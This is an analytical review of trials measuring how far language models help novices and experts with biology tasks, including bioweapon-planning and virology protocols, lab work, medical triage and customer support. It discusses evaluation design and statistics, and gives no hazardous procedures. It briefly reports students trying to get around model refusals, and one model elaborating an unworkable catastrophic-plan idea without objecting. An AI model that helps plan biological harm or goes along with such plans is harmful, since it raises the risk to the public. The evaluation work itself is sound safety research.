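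OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, in which people worked alone. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks in a session of up to five hours. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

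Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively, perhaps only because models write long answers and people leave out details they have found. GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks seem easier.

None of these differences was statistically significant, partly because of how OpenAI tested them. A researcher who tests many outcomes at the usual 5% level can expect about one false alarm in every 20 tests. To prevent this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, for example, each p-value would have to be below 0.25%. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

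Picking out that one result afterwards would defeat the purpose of the correction. But OpenAI also argues that standard statistical practice guards against false alarms, whereas in a warning system it is more important not to miss a real danger. A larger trial would address both concerns. With 25 people in each group and the usual two-sided 5% test, a trial has only about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the typical spread between participants. Smaller effects are easy to miss, and the correction makes them even harder to detect.

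The measured uplift from GPT-4 was larger for experts than for students, but the two groups used different versions of the model, so the difference could come from the models, the people or both. The experts had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard one. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and students spent some of their time trying to get around the safeguards.

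OpenAI also found that relevant information was easier to find without AI than its researchers had expected. It concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold people back than a lack of information. When people already score well using the internet alone, a model has less room to improve their scores.

### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a much larger effect with newer models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants could compare answers from several models.

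The researchers ran two experiments side by side. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six sets over two months, switching between working with models and without them. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on longer computer tasks from the other two sets. Most did one task, either with models or without. The time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology, the planning task in which everyone started with the key paper.

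Overall, access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. People with models did better than people without them on every set except Long-Form Virology. On one programming task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On another, everyone in both groups scored zero.

Novices who used language models outscored experts on two of the written tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test contains practical questions about laboratory work with disease-causing organisms.

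| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%.

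The experts, however, spent only 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while the novices could spend up to 90. The experts could use the internet but not AI or colleagues, so looking up an unfamiliar detail could take much of their time. Novices without models barely changed their scores as they worked, but extra time might have helped the experts more, because they would have a better idea of what to look for. The comparison therefore shows only that novices with models can outscore experts who have much less time. The comparison between the two groups of novices doesn't have this problem, because both had the same time limit.

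The marking also makes the gains look dramatic. Each question on both tests listed 4 to 10 statements, and participants got credit only if they picked out all the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, or about 6%, so the internet-only novices may have done little better than chance on the virology test.

Suppose a question has five statements and a novice judges each one correctly 55% of the time. If these judgements are independent, the novice gets all five right 5% of the time (0.55 to the fifth power). Raising accuracy on each statement to 77% raises that to 27%, so a moderate improvement in judgement could produce a fivefold improvement in the score. All-or-nothing marking suits work in which one mistake spoils the result, but it exaggerates how much more the group with models understood. That group also did better when the researchers gave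 partial credit, so all-or-nothing marking did not create the effect.

The confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 2.63 to 6.87, but even at the lower end, models more than doubled the odds of success. A bigger worry is that ten people supplied all the results on the six written sets. Most were on-site staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, so those without models had little reason to persist with a question they found baffling. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which most novices lack. The weak incentives and this experience could both make the uplift larger than it would be for a typical, motivated beginner.

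### Which kind of help raised the scores

In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with models most often said that explaining concepts was the most useful kind of help, followed by finding information. Only 12% chose detecting errors. Comments from the internet-only group fit this ranking. One participant found the sources "far too complex for me to understand" and thought a model could have simplified the terms.

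Yet when the researchers had a language model classify what participants had written, the results pointed to error correction, which rose by 37 percentage points. Participants explained their own reasoning about as often with models as without them.

These findings can both be true. Users easily notice and appreciate a clear explanation, which may also be how they discover a mistake. One participant noticed that two models gave different answers to a question and searched elsewhere to find out why. That participant might have called the help an explanation, while a researcher would probably have called it error correction.

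The 37-point estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 67 points. A model classified the responses without group labels, but participants with models wrote 92 words per response on average, compared with 41 for the others, and a longer response has more room to mention a correction. Many responses also seemed to contain text written by a model, so a correction in the text may not have been the participant's own.

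The unadjusted figures show a much smaller difference. Among participants with models, 17% made at least one major correction, compared with 10% of those without. Zhang and colleagues caution against using these shares to compare the groups, and their larger estimate comes from a statistical model that gives every question within a test equal weight. Even so, models plausibly made corrections more common, but so few participants made any that the size of the estimated increase is doubtful.

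A simpler possibility is that the models answered the questions for the participants. About 81% of participants with models asked for a direct answer at least once. Someone who pastes in a multiple-choice question and copies the reply doesn't need to understand an explanation or correct a mistake. Participants who deferred more to the models also tended to score higher. Copying helps on a test, but it would be less useful on a project where people have to work out the right questions themselves.

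Researchers could separate these kinds of help by giving one group a model that only explains terms, another a model that only finds sources, and a third a model that only checks finished answers. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone in the assisted group the full range of help, so they had to infer which kinds mattered from opinions and written responses.

### Why models often did better alone

If much of the benefit came from the models' answers, a novice who accepted every answer from the best model should have scored about as well as that model. Most participants scored well below it.

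| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

A rough calculation shows how much good advice novices may have rejected or never received. Suppose that on each question of the molecular biology test they gave either the best model's answer, which was right 49% of the time, or their own, which was right 5% of the time. To score 25%, they would have needed to use the model's answer slightly less than half the time.

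Some participants probably distrusted good answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83% of participants with models tried to verify something a model had told them, and 52% expressed doubt about which model to believe. A novice who checks a correct answer but can't follow the evidence may replace it with a wrong one. Others may have asked unclear questions or relied on a weaker model. Participants couldn't know in advance which model would do best on a particular test.

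The exceptions in the table are weaker than they look. On the Human Pathogen test, novices with models only matched the average model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, people's apparent contribution amounts to about one correct answer. The researchers used only 18 of its questions, so the novices' score of 27.8% is equivalent to five correct answers and the best model's 21.1% to about four. A few participants had also found questions from this test posted online. On Long-Form Virology, novices with models beat the average model mainly because some models refused to do the task.

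These results suggest that the trial understates what a more skilled user could get from the same models. They also show that involving people doesn't necessarily improve the answers. The models made confidence a somewhat better guide to accuracy, but participants in both groups were overconfident. When they said they were completely confident, people with models scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for people without them.

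### Plans and protocols by non-experts

A written plan may provide better evidence than a quiz of whether a model could help someone carry out a project. In 2025, Anthropic reported several trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

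According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies' practices, each group had only 8 to 10 participants. They were hired through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The comparison lists no human uplift trials for the other six companies. These include OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial was presumably too old to count.

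Anthropic presents its results as an update to RAND's and attributes the change to better models. Better models are probably the main reason, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards that had frustrated some of RAND's teams. In a fair test of progress, similar people would use the old and new models under the same conditions. Brent and McKelvey were more worried in their paper for RAND, but they did not repeat the team exercise.

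A government trial also found a large effect. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) compared with people who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9.

Because 4.7 is an odds ratio, people with models were not necessarily almost five times as likely to succeed. The effect would be substantial if 10% of the internet-only group had written a feasible protocol, compared with 34% of the group with models, and also if the shares had been 40% and 76%.

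In its tests, the UK AI Security Institute scores model-written protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It has checked a selection of these protocols in a laboratory, which makes the scores more credible than an expert's impression alone. But a protocol that is feasible for a trained scientist may still be too difficult for the non-expert who wrote it.

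The result also differs from Zhang and colleagues' finding on Long-Form Virology, where models gave novices no measurable advantage, perhaps because everyone already had the key paper.

### Plans by biologists, and fatal errors

By 2026, Anthropic was testing whether its models could help trained scientists with harder work. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. They had 16 working hours. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed.

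Graders marked the protocols out of 96 points and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The biologists with Mythos Preview scored significantly higher than those with only the internet, reportedly averaging 0.64 of the maximum compared with 0.37. But nobody produced a complete protocol. Protocols from the biologists with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6, and the best protocol from either group had two.

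A protocol with four fatal errors will fail just as surely as one with seven if someone follows it exactly. An improved score could therefore mean no change at all in the result. Fewer errors still help a person who can find and fix them, and they make a flawless protocol more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent of the others:

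| Average number of critical errors | Chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (with Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (with Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result) | 15% |

On these assumptions, going from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview makes a flawless protocol about 27 times as likely, but still very unlikely. A further improvement of similar size would matter much more in practice. The percentages are not predictions, because real errors are not independent and some are much harder to avoid than others. But they illustrate how models could make steadily fewer errors for some time without producing a workable plan, and then start to produce workable plans fairly often.

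The groups were too small to measure that trend precisely. In an earlier trial, biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, one fewer than those using its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days rather than three to complete their 16 hours, which may have helped, but with groups of ten the difference could also be chance.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an agent with more tools. These averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the biologists'. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, it isn't clear that the participants improved on what the model could do alone, even though here they had doctorates in biology.

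In a separate exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a catastrophic biological event. Expert graders found technical gaps in even the best plans, and judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases, the user proposed an idea that couldn't work, and the model filled in the details without objecting. Such help can make a plan longer and more convincing without making it more likely to work. All ten participants had the model, so the exercise relied on the graders' opinions about uplift instead of a comparison with people who had only the internet.

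More than a dozen specialists also questioned Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Several of the specialists said the model helped most with subjects the user knew least about. One expert warned that this impression might arise partly because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field, which would make users' opinions of a model least reliable on unfamiliar subjects.

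Later assessments still depend on a few experts' judgements. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological tests, agrees that this newer model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel weapon. But it criticises the evidence because fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some evaluations, only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons, and Anthropic had not disclosed any check by an outside organisation.

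## Trials in the laboratory

Few studies have tested whether a language model helps a novice carry out a written plan in the laboratory. In the largest, which Hong and colleagues ran in summer 2025, novices with models were no more likely to finish the main sequence of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. The models may still have helped with individual steps. A later review of the participants' notebooks suggests that many failures began with a wrong choice at the computer.

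### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site, a research nonprofit, hosted the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 novices had a total of 156 hours to work on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They started by measuring small volumes of liquid. The other tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main endpoint, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was finishing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

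Most participants were undergraduates. They received no training in the tasks and could not prepare for them between sessions. The language-model group had access to the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could contribute.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) |
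|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people with only the internet completed the core sequence, compared with four with models. People with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

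Growing cells came closest to statistical significance, with P = 0.059 on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm, gives roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). Similar numbers dropped out of each group, so dropout probably didn't distort the comparison much. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so a single result at this level is only suggestive.

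Participants had to succeed in growing cells before they could attempt the virus, and more people with models reached that stage. Of the 53 who did, 14 (26%) produced the virus, compared with 9 of 42 (21%) in the internet-only group. Nearly half of the six-point gap in the table comes from the difference in how many people could attempt the virus.

AI companies had an interest in the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that supplied the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main endpoint publicly before the participants started, and the blinded analysis left little room to bias the result.

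### What the result rules out

In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had forecast that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. Both forecasts were too high, the second by a wide margin. If each person with a model had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million.

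The trial is weaker evidence against the forecasters' estimate of the relative benefit. They expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The measured risk ratio was 0.79, but its confidence interval extends to 2.62 and so includes the forecast value.

The absolute difference is more informative. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models, with a confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The forecast gain of 15 points is well outside that range, so models did not produce it under the trial's conditions. They could still have enabled an extra six or seven novices in every hundred to finish, which would have doubled the internet-only rate.

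According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. It also gave a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. About one novice in 15 completed the core tasks using only public material and a well-stocked laboratory, so the need for hands-on skill did not stop everyone, even without a teacher. But because the trial simplified the work, the figure is weak evidence of how many could complete a whole project alone.

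Models seemed to help most with growing cells and made no visible difference to assembling DNA. This was nearly the reverse of what Hong and colleagues had assumed in their planning figures. Their assumption was reasonable, since growing cells depends on careful technique while assembling DNA begins with work on a computer. Success at assembling DNA was also far lower than expected in both groups.

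### Signs of a smaller benefit

Participants with models seemed to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17.) People with models also succeeded with the cells about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

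The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not independent. Everyone who completes the fourth step of a task has also completed the first three, so a few extra people who start well can put their group ahead at every later step. If the steps were independent and models made no difference, a result this lopsided in the models' favour would occur about once in 180,000 trials. Using a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, Hong and colleagues estimated the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

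The DNA task required participants to make two products. Twenty-two people with models and 18 with only the internet made at least one product that was correct or nearly so. Only 12 of the 22 finished the task, compared with 14 of the 18. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference.

The researchers also pooled the five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They assumed that a model's effects on different tasks are similar but not identical, so a task with many successes can inform the estimate for a task with few. They also allowed for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that models multiply the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the method's assumptions hold). Under the same assumptions, there is roughly a one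 in seven chance that models make no difference or lower the success rate.

For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the pooled estimate is 1.32. Only nine people completed the sequence, so the method gives their results limited weight and draws on other tasks where people with models did better, which reverses the direction.

Whether pooling the tasks is justified depends on how similar they are. About 217 of the roughly 279 successes across the five tasks came from measuring liquids and growing cells, the two tasks that most people completed. If models help with easier laboratory work but not with the hardest parts, the pooled figure overstates their effect on the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is better treated as a reason to run a larger trial than as a second conclusion. A modest benefit is the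 most likely explanation of the results as a whole.

### How participants used the models

Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 messages a day. Some hardly used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (chunks of text somewhat shorter than a word). Four in ten never uploaded an image.

Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check. The odds ratio of 1.39 slightly favoured heavier use, but its confidence interval, from 0.71 to 2.73, is consistent with heavy users doing worse or much better. Uploading more images made no apparent difference either.

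The advice may still have helped. People who are stuck ask more questions, so heavy use can be a sign of trouble. A beginner whose cells grew at the first attempt would have had little reason to keep asking. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of access, or train some participants to use the models better.

A participant's ability seems to have mattered about as much as access to a model. Each additional standard deviation on a test of reasoning with shapes and patterns was associated with 1.91 times the odds of succeeding with the cells. Access to a model was associated with about 1.8 times the odds, calculated from the success rates. Previous experience of biology made almost no difference, though nobody in the trial had much. The reasoning result is less certain because participants took the test at the end of the eight weeks, and 26 never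 took it.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey some techniques better than text, such as keeping a culture free of contamination or recognising healthy cells. Both groups could watch the same videos, so a model could add little to skills the videos already taught well.

The comparison with "any single model" may understate how many people found the models helpful, because participants divided their use among three companies' models. OpenAI's produced about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. If participants divided their praise in the same way, YouTube could come first even though more of them found at least one model helpful than found YouTube helpful. Participants also used the models more often than any one website.

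### Wrong choices before the bench

A closer look at the DNA task, published by researchers at SecureBio and RAND in November 2026, suggests that clumsiness may not fully explain why novices failed at laboratory work. Before starting at the bench, participants had to pick the right components from a supplied collection and choose a suitable method for joining them. These steps required only reading and computing, so a good model should have been able to help.

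Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, Hong and colleagues recorded 56 as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to finish, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the laboratory work. But when Rodriguez and colleagues examined the requests, they found that many people had asked for several components, with the correct ones among them. They then checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in the last attempt.

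| Outcome of the DNA task, by last attempt | People with models |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right components and method but did not finish | 17 |
| Finished | 12 |

By this count, 33 of the 77 people used the right components, and 29 of those also used the right method. Of the 65 who did not finish, 31 had made a wrong choice that would have caused the attempt to fail regardless of their laboratory skill. Only 17 are known to have failed after making every choice correctly.

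Rodriguez and colleagues divide the 12 successes by the 29 people who could have succeeded, and conclude that the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. The original coding implied 12 out of 56, or 21%. They acknowledge that nobody can know how the people who chose wrongly would have done in the hands-on part.

There is good reason to think the participants who chose the wrong components would have done worse than the 29 who chose correctly. Choosing correctly takes care and persistence, which also help at the bench, so those who chose wrongly might well have made more mistakes there too. Counting only the last attempt adds another bias. Suppose a participant chose correctly, made a handling error, blamed the components and switched to the wrong ones. The table would list that person under wrong components, even though the handling error came first. Everyone who finished,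 however, necessarily appears among the 29. For both reasons, 41% is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

Even so, better advice could have helped noticeably more people finish. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the group. If the 31 who had chosen wrongly had instead chosen correctly but succeeded at only half that rate, about 18 would have finished, or 24%. In either case most of the group would still have failed, but the share finishing would have been higher than the internet-only group's 18%.

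These counts identify where people with models went wrong, but they leave out the group that had only search engines, so they can't show whether the models made the choice easier or harder. The search-engine group may have made just as many wrong choices. Fourteen of its members finished, about the same number as in the group with models, and Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, although the notebooks suggest that this measure was too generous. Measuring uplift would require the same recount for both groups.

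The conversations provide evidence that the models themselves were at fault. According to Hong and colleagues, people easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to get them right. The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar weakness in its own tests that year. Models could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to put them together in the right order.

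The public-information argument also fits this part of the task poorly. General explanations of the methods are easy to find, but the correct choice depended on the particular collection the researchers had supplied, so no website could have listed it. Participants had to apply public knowledge to their own case. A model that can do this reliably gives its user help that a web page can't, but the models available in mid-2025 often failed to do it.

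### Newer models and the same mistakes

Models have since improved at this kind of work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much more sensitive to badly written prompts. That matters especially for novices, because someone who doesn't understand a task is likely to describe it badly or leave out something the model needs. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

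This evidence concerns the models' advice and involved no new participants. To benefit, a novice would still have to ask about the choice at the right moment, supply the relevant files and follow the answer instead of some other source. The novice would then have to do the bench work, which 17 of the 29 people with the right components and method had not finished. Better advice on one step would turn some failures into successes and move others to a later step, but only a new trial can show how many of each.

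The finding weakens a common argument based on the 2025 result, that the need for hands-on skill will keep protecting against misuse however models change, because many participants had already gone wrong at the computer. SecureBio had argued a month earlier that people exaggerate the barrier of tacit knowledge, so its researchers may have been looking for a result like this, but notebook entries are a fairly objective record.

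### Ten novices at Los Alamos

A much smaller study leaned the other way. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1. They had to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, which takes about three days.

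On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After the second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper gives the total without it as three, but also states that one more person succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the total two.

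The researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, including with the wording of prompts. This was sensible in a pilot because it let them watch people attempt every stage. But some of the successes depended on having an expert in the room, which people using a search engine or chatbot would not normally have. The results are equally consistent with a large benefit and no benefit.

The study's observations of people at work are more useful than its success rates. In early sessions, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, but they found it distracting and went back to text. That version also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model mostly avoided making up details like this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. Neither problem would show up in a test that scores whether a written answer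 is correct.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that trials of this kind shouldn't aim for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that large laboratory trials are too hard to run. Instead, they say researchers should record in detail where people get stuck and how the model helps or misleads them. The notebooks from the larger trial support the case for detailed records, because they revealed a cause of failure that the success rates didn't show. But detailed observation can't replace a comparison group, because a researcher who watches someone solve a problem with a model can't tell whether that person would have solved it with a search engine.

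They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that most people can manage leaves no room for a model to improve the results. The core sequence in the larger trial was that hard, but hardly anyone completed it with a model either, so it yielded little information about the size of the effect. Their other suggestion is to divide the work into segments and let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before, which would help with this problem. In the larger trial, anyone who could not grow cells never got to try producing the virus.

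### The UK government's laboratory studies

The UK AI Security Institute has reported the most favourable results for models. In its internal studies, novices with access to a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The institute relates this to its written troubleshooting tests, where the best models of 2025 scored almost 90% higher than human experts. In mid-2025 it also saw models beat experts for the first time on questions about photographs like those a novice might send from the laboratory.

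The institute's summary of the laboratory work doesn't give the number of participants, success rates or any figures for people without a model. Five people in the American trial completed its core sequence without a model, so the fact that some novices succeeded with one is not evidence of uplift. The institute may have stronger evidence than it has published, but outsiders can't assess it.

Its finding about heavier use appears to contradict the Massachusetts result. The two studies may have differed in their tasks, their models, or how well participants had learned to use them. The results may also be compatible, because the confidence interval in the Massachusetts trial was wide enough to include a substantial benefit from heavier use. Neither study assigned the amount of use at random. A determined person may both ask more questions and work for longer, in which case the two would rise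 together even if the answers didn't help.

### People who already have laboratory skills

All of these studies tested beginners. Trained biologists might gain more from the same model, because they can report problems accurately and notice wrong answers. But they also need less help, and they have colleagues to ask. It is not known which effect is stronger in laboratory work. METR has called for pilot trials with experts but warns that these will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

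*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal in their ordinary work but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This fits the gap between written tests and bench work among novices, and suggests that inexperience is not the only cause. For example, cells take as long to grow for an expert as for a beginner, with or without a model's advice. But the report isn't a randomised comparison of scientists working with and without AI.

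## Medicine, programming and cybercrime: fields where the information was already public

The public-information argument can also be tested outside biology. Health websites, programming manuals and lists of known software flaws were public long before language models. If information were all that people lacked, they should already do well in these fields, and a model should add little. It would count against the argument if people did clearly better with a model than with the internet. A result showing no gain is harder to interpret, because people may do equally badly with and without a model.

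### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the plausible conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge.

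The models knew the answers much more often than their users ended up giving them:

| How often at least one relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

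People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used models, which implies that at most about 48% of the control group succeeded. Using a model made no significant difference to how often people chose the right course of action. People in all four groups chose correctly about 43% of the time, while the models working alone did so 56% of the time on average.

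The exchange failed in two ways. First, in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, users began with only part of the information the model needed, though in seven of those they mentioned further symptoms later. Second, users didn't recognise good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

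The models also made mistakes. When two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one reply correctly recommended emergency care, but the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports an expert's objection that the comparison with models working alone is somewhat misleading. It certainly flatters the models, because doctors had written the scenarios and a real patient doesn't come with a tidy summary. But the participants had the same text in front of them, and many still passed on only part of it.

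The trial's results fit neither side of the wider argument well. The control group could use the whole internet but failed to name a relevant condition more than half the time, so public information was not enough. Access to a model that could nearly always name one did not make up the difference. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their scores in each scenario were unrelated to those of real people, so a developer can't use them to predict how well the public will do.

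The participants earned £2.25 each and were dealing with imaginary illnesses, so they had less reason to persist than someone who was really ill. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better, particularly if they ask for missing details. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) offers some support for this. In that study, 130 people compared an assistant designed to ask about their circumstances with the ordinary model it was built on, and found the first more helpful and better tailored to them. However, these ratings reflect what people liked, which could include wrong answers.

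Asking the right questions is still difficult for models. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which 32 models had to request clinical information one item at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 68.1% overall for diagnosis, treatment and weighing alternative explanations. All 32 models were weakest at weighing alternatives, averaging 43.6%. No patients took part, so the test doesn't measure how models cope when a patient misunderstands a question or forgets a symptom.

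Huazhong University of Science and Technology has finished a larger trial with the public, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which compared people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a conventional search engine. The university says the trial ran from April to July 2025 and enrolled 6,360 people. Its results do not appear to have been published. They would be a more direct test of uplift over search than the British trial, whose control group could use anything they normally would.

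### Customer support

Models have clearly helped inexperienced workers in customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support workers at a large software company while it introduced an assistant built on GPT-3. The workers answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat, and spent much of each chat diagnosing the problem. The assistant suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Because the rollout was gradual, the researchers could compare workers who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet.

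Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was 30% among the less skilled and less experienced, while the best workers became slightly faster but gave slightly worse help. Workers who had the assistant and had been in the job for two months did as well as workers without it who had been there for more than six months.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less skilled workers' messages came to resemble those of the best workers, and suggest in their 2023 draft that the assistant "disseminates the potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers". Workers retained some of this knowledge. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, people who had been using the assistant were still more productive than before they had it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. In several short experiments, by contrast, people who lost access to a model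 did worse than people who had never had one. Months of dealing with real customers may give workers more chance to learn from good suggestions than a 15-minute exercise does.

The benefit was largest for moderately rare problems. Workers already knew how to handle the common ones, and the assistant's training data had too few examples of the rarest for it to help much. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a model should help most with problems that are well documented but unfamiliar to the user.

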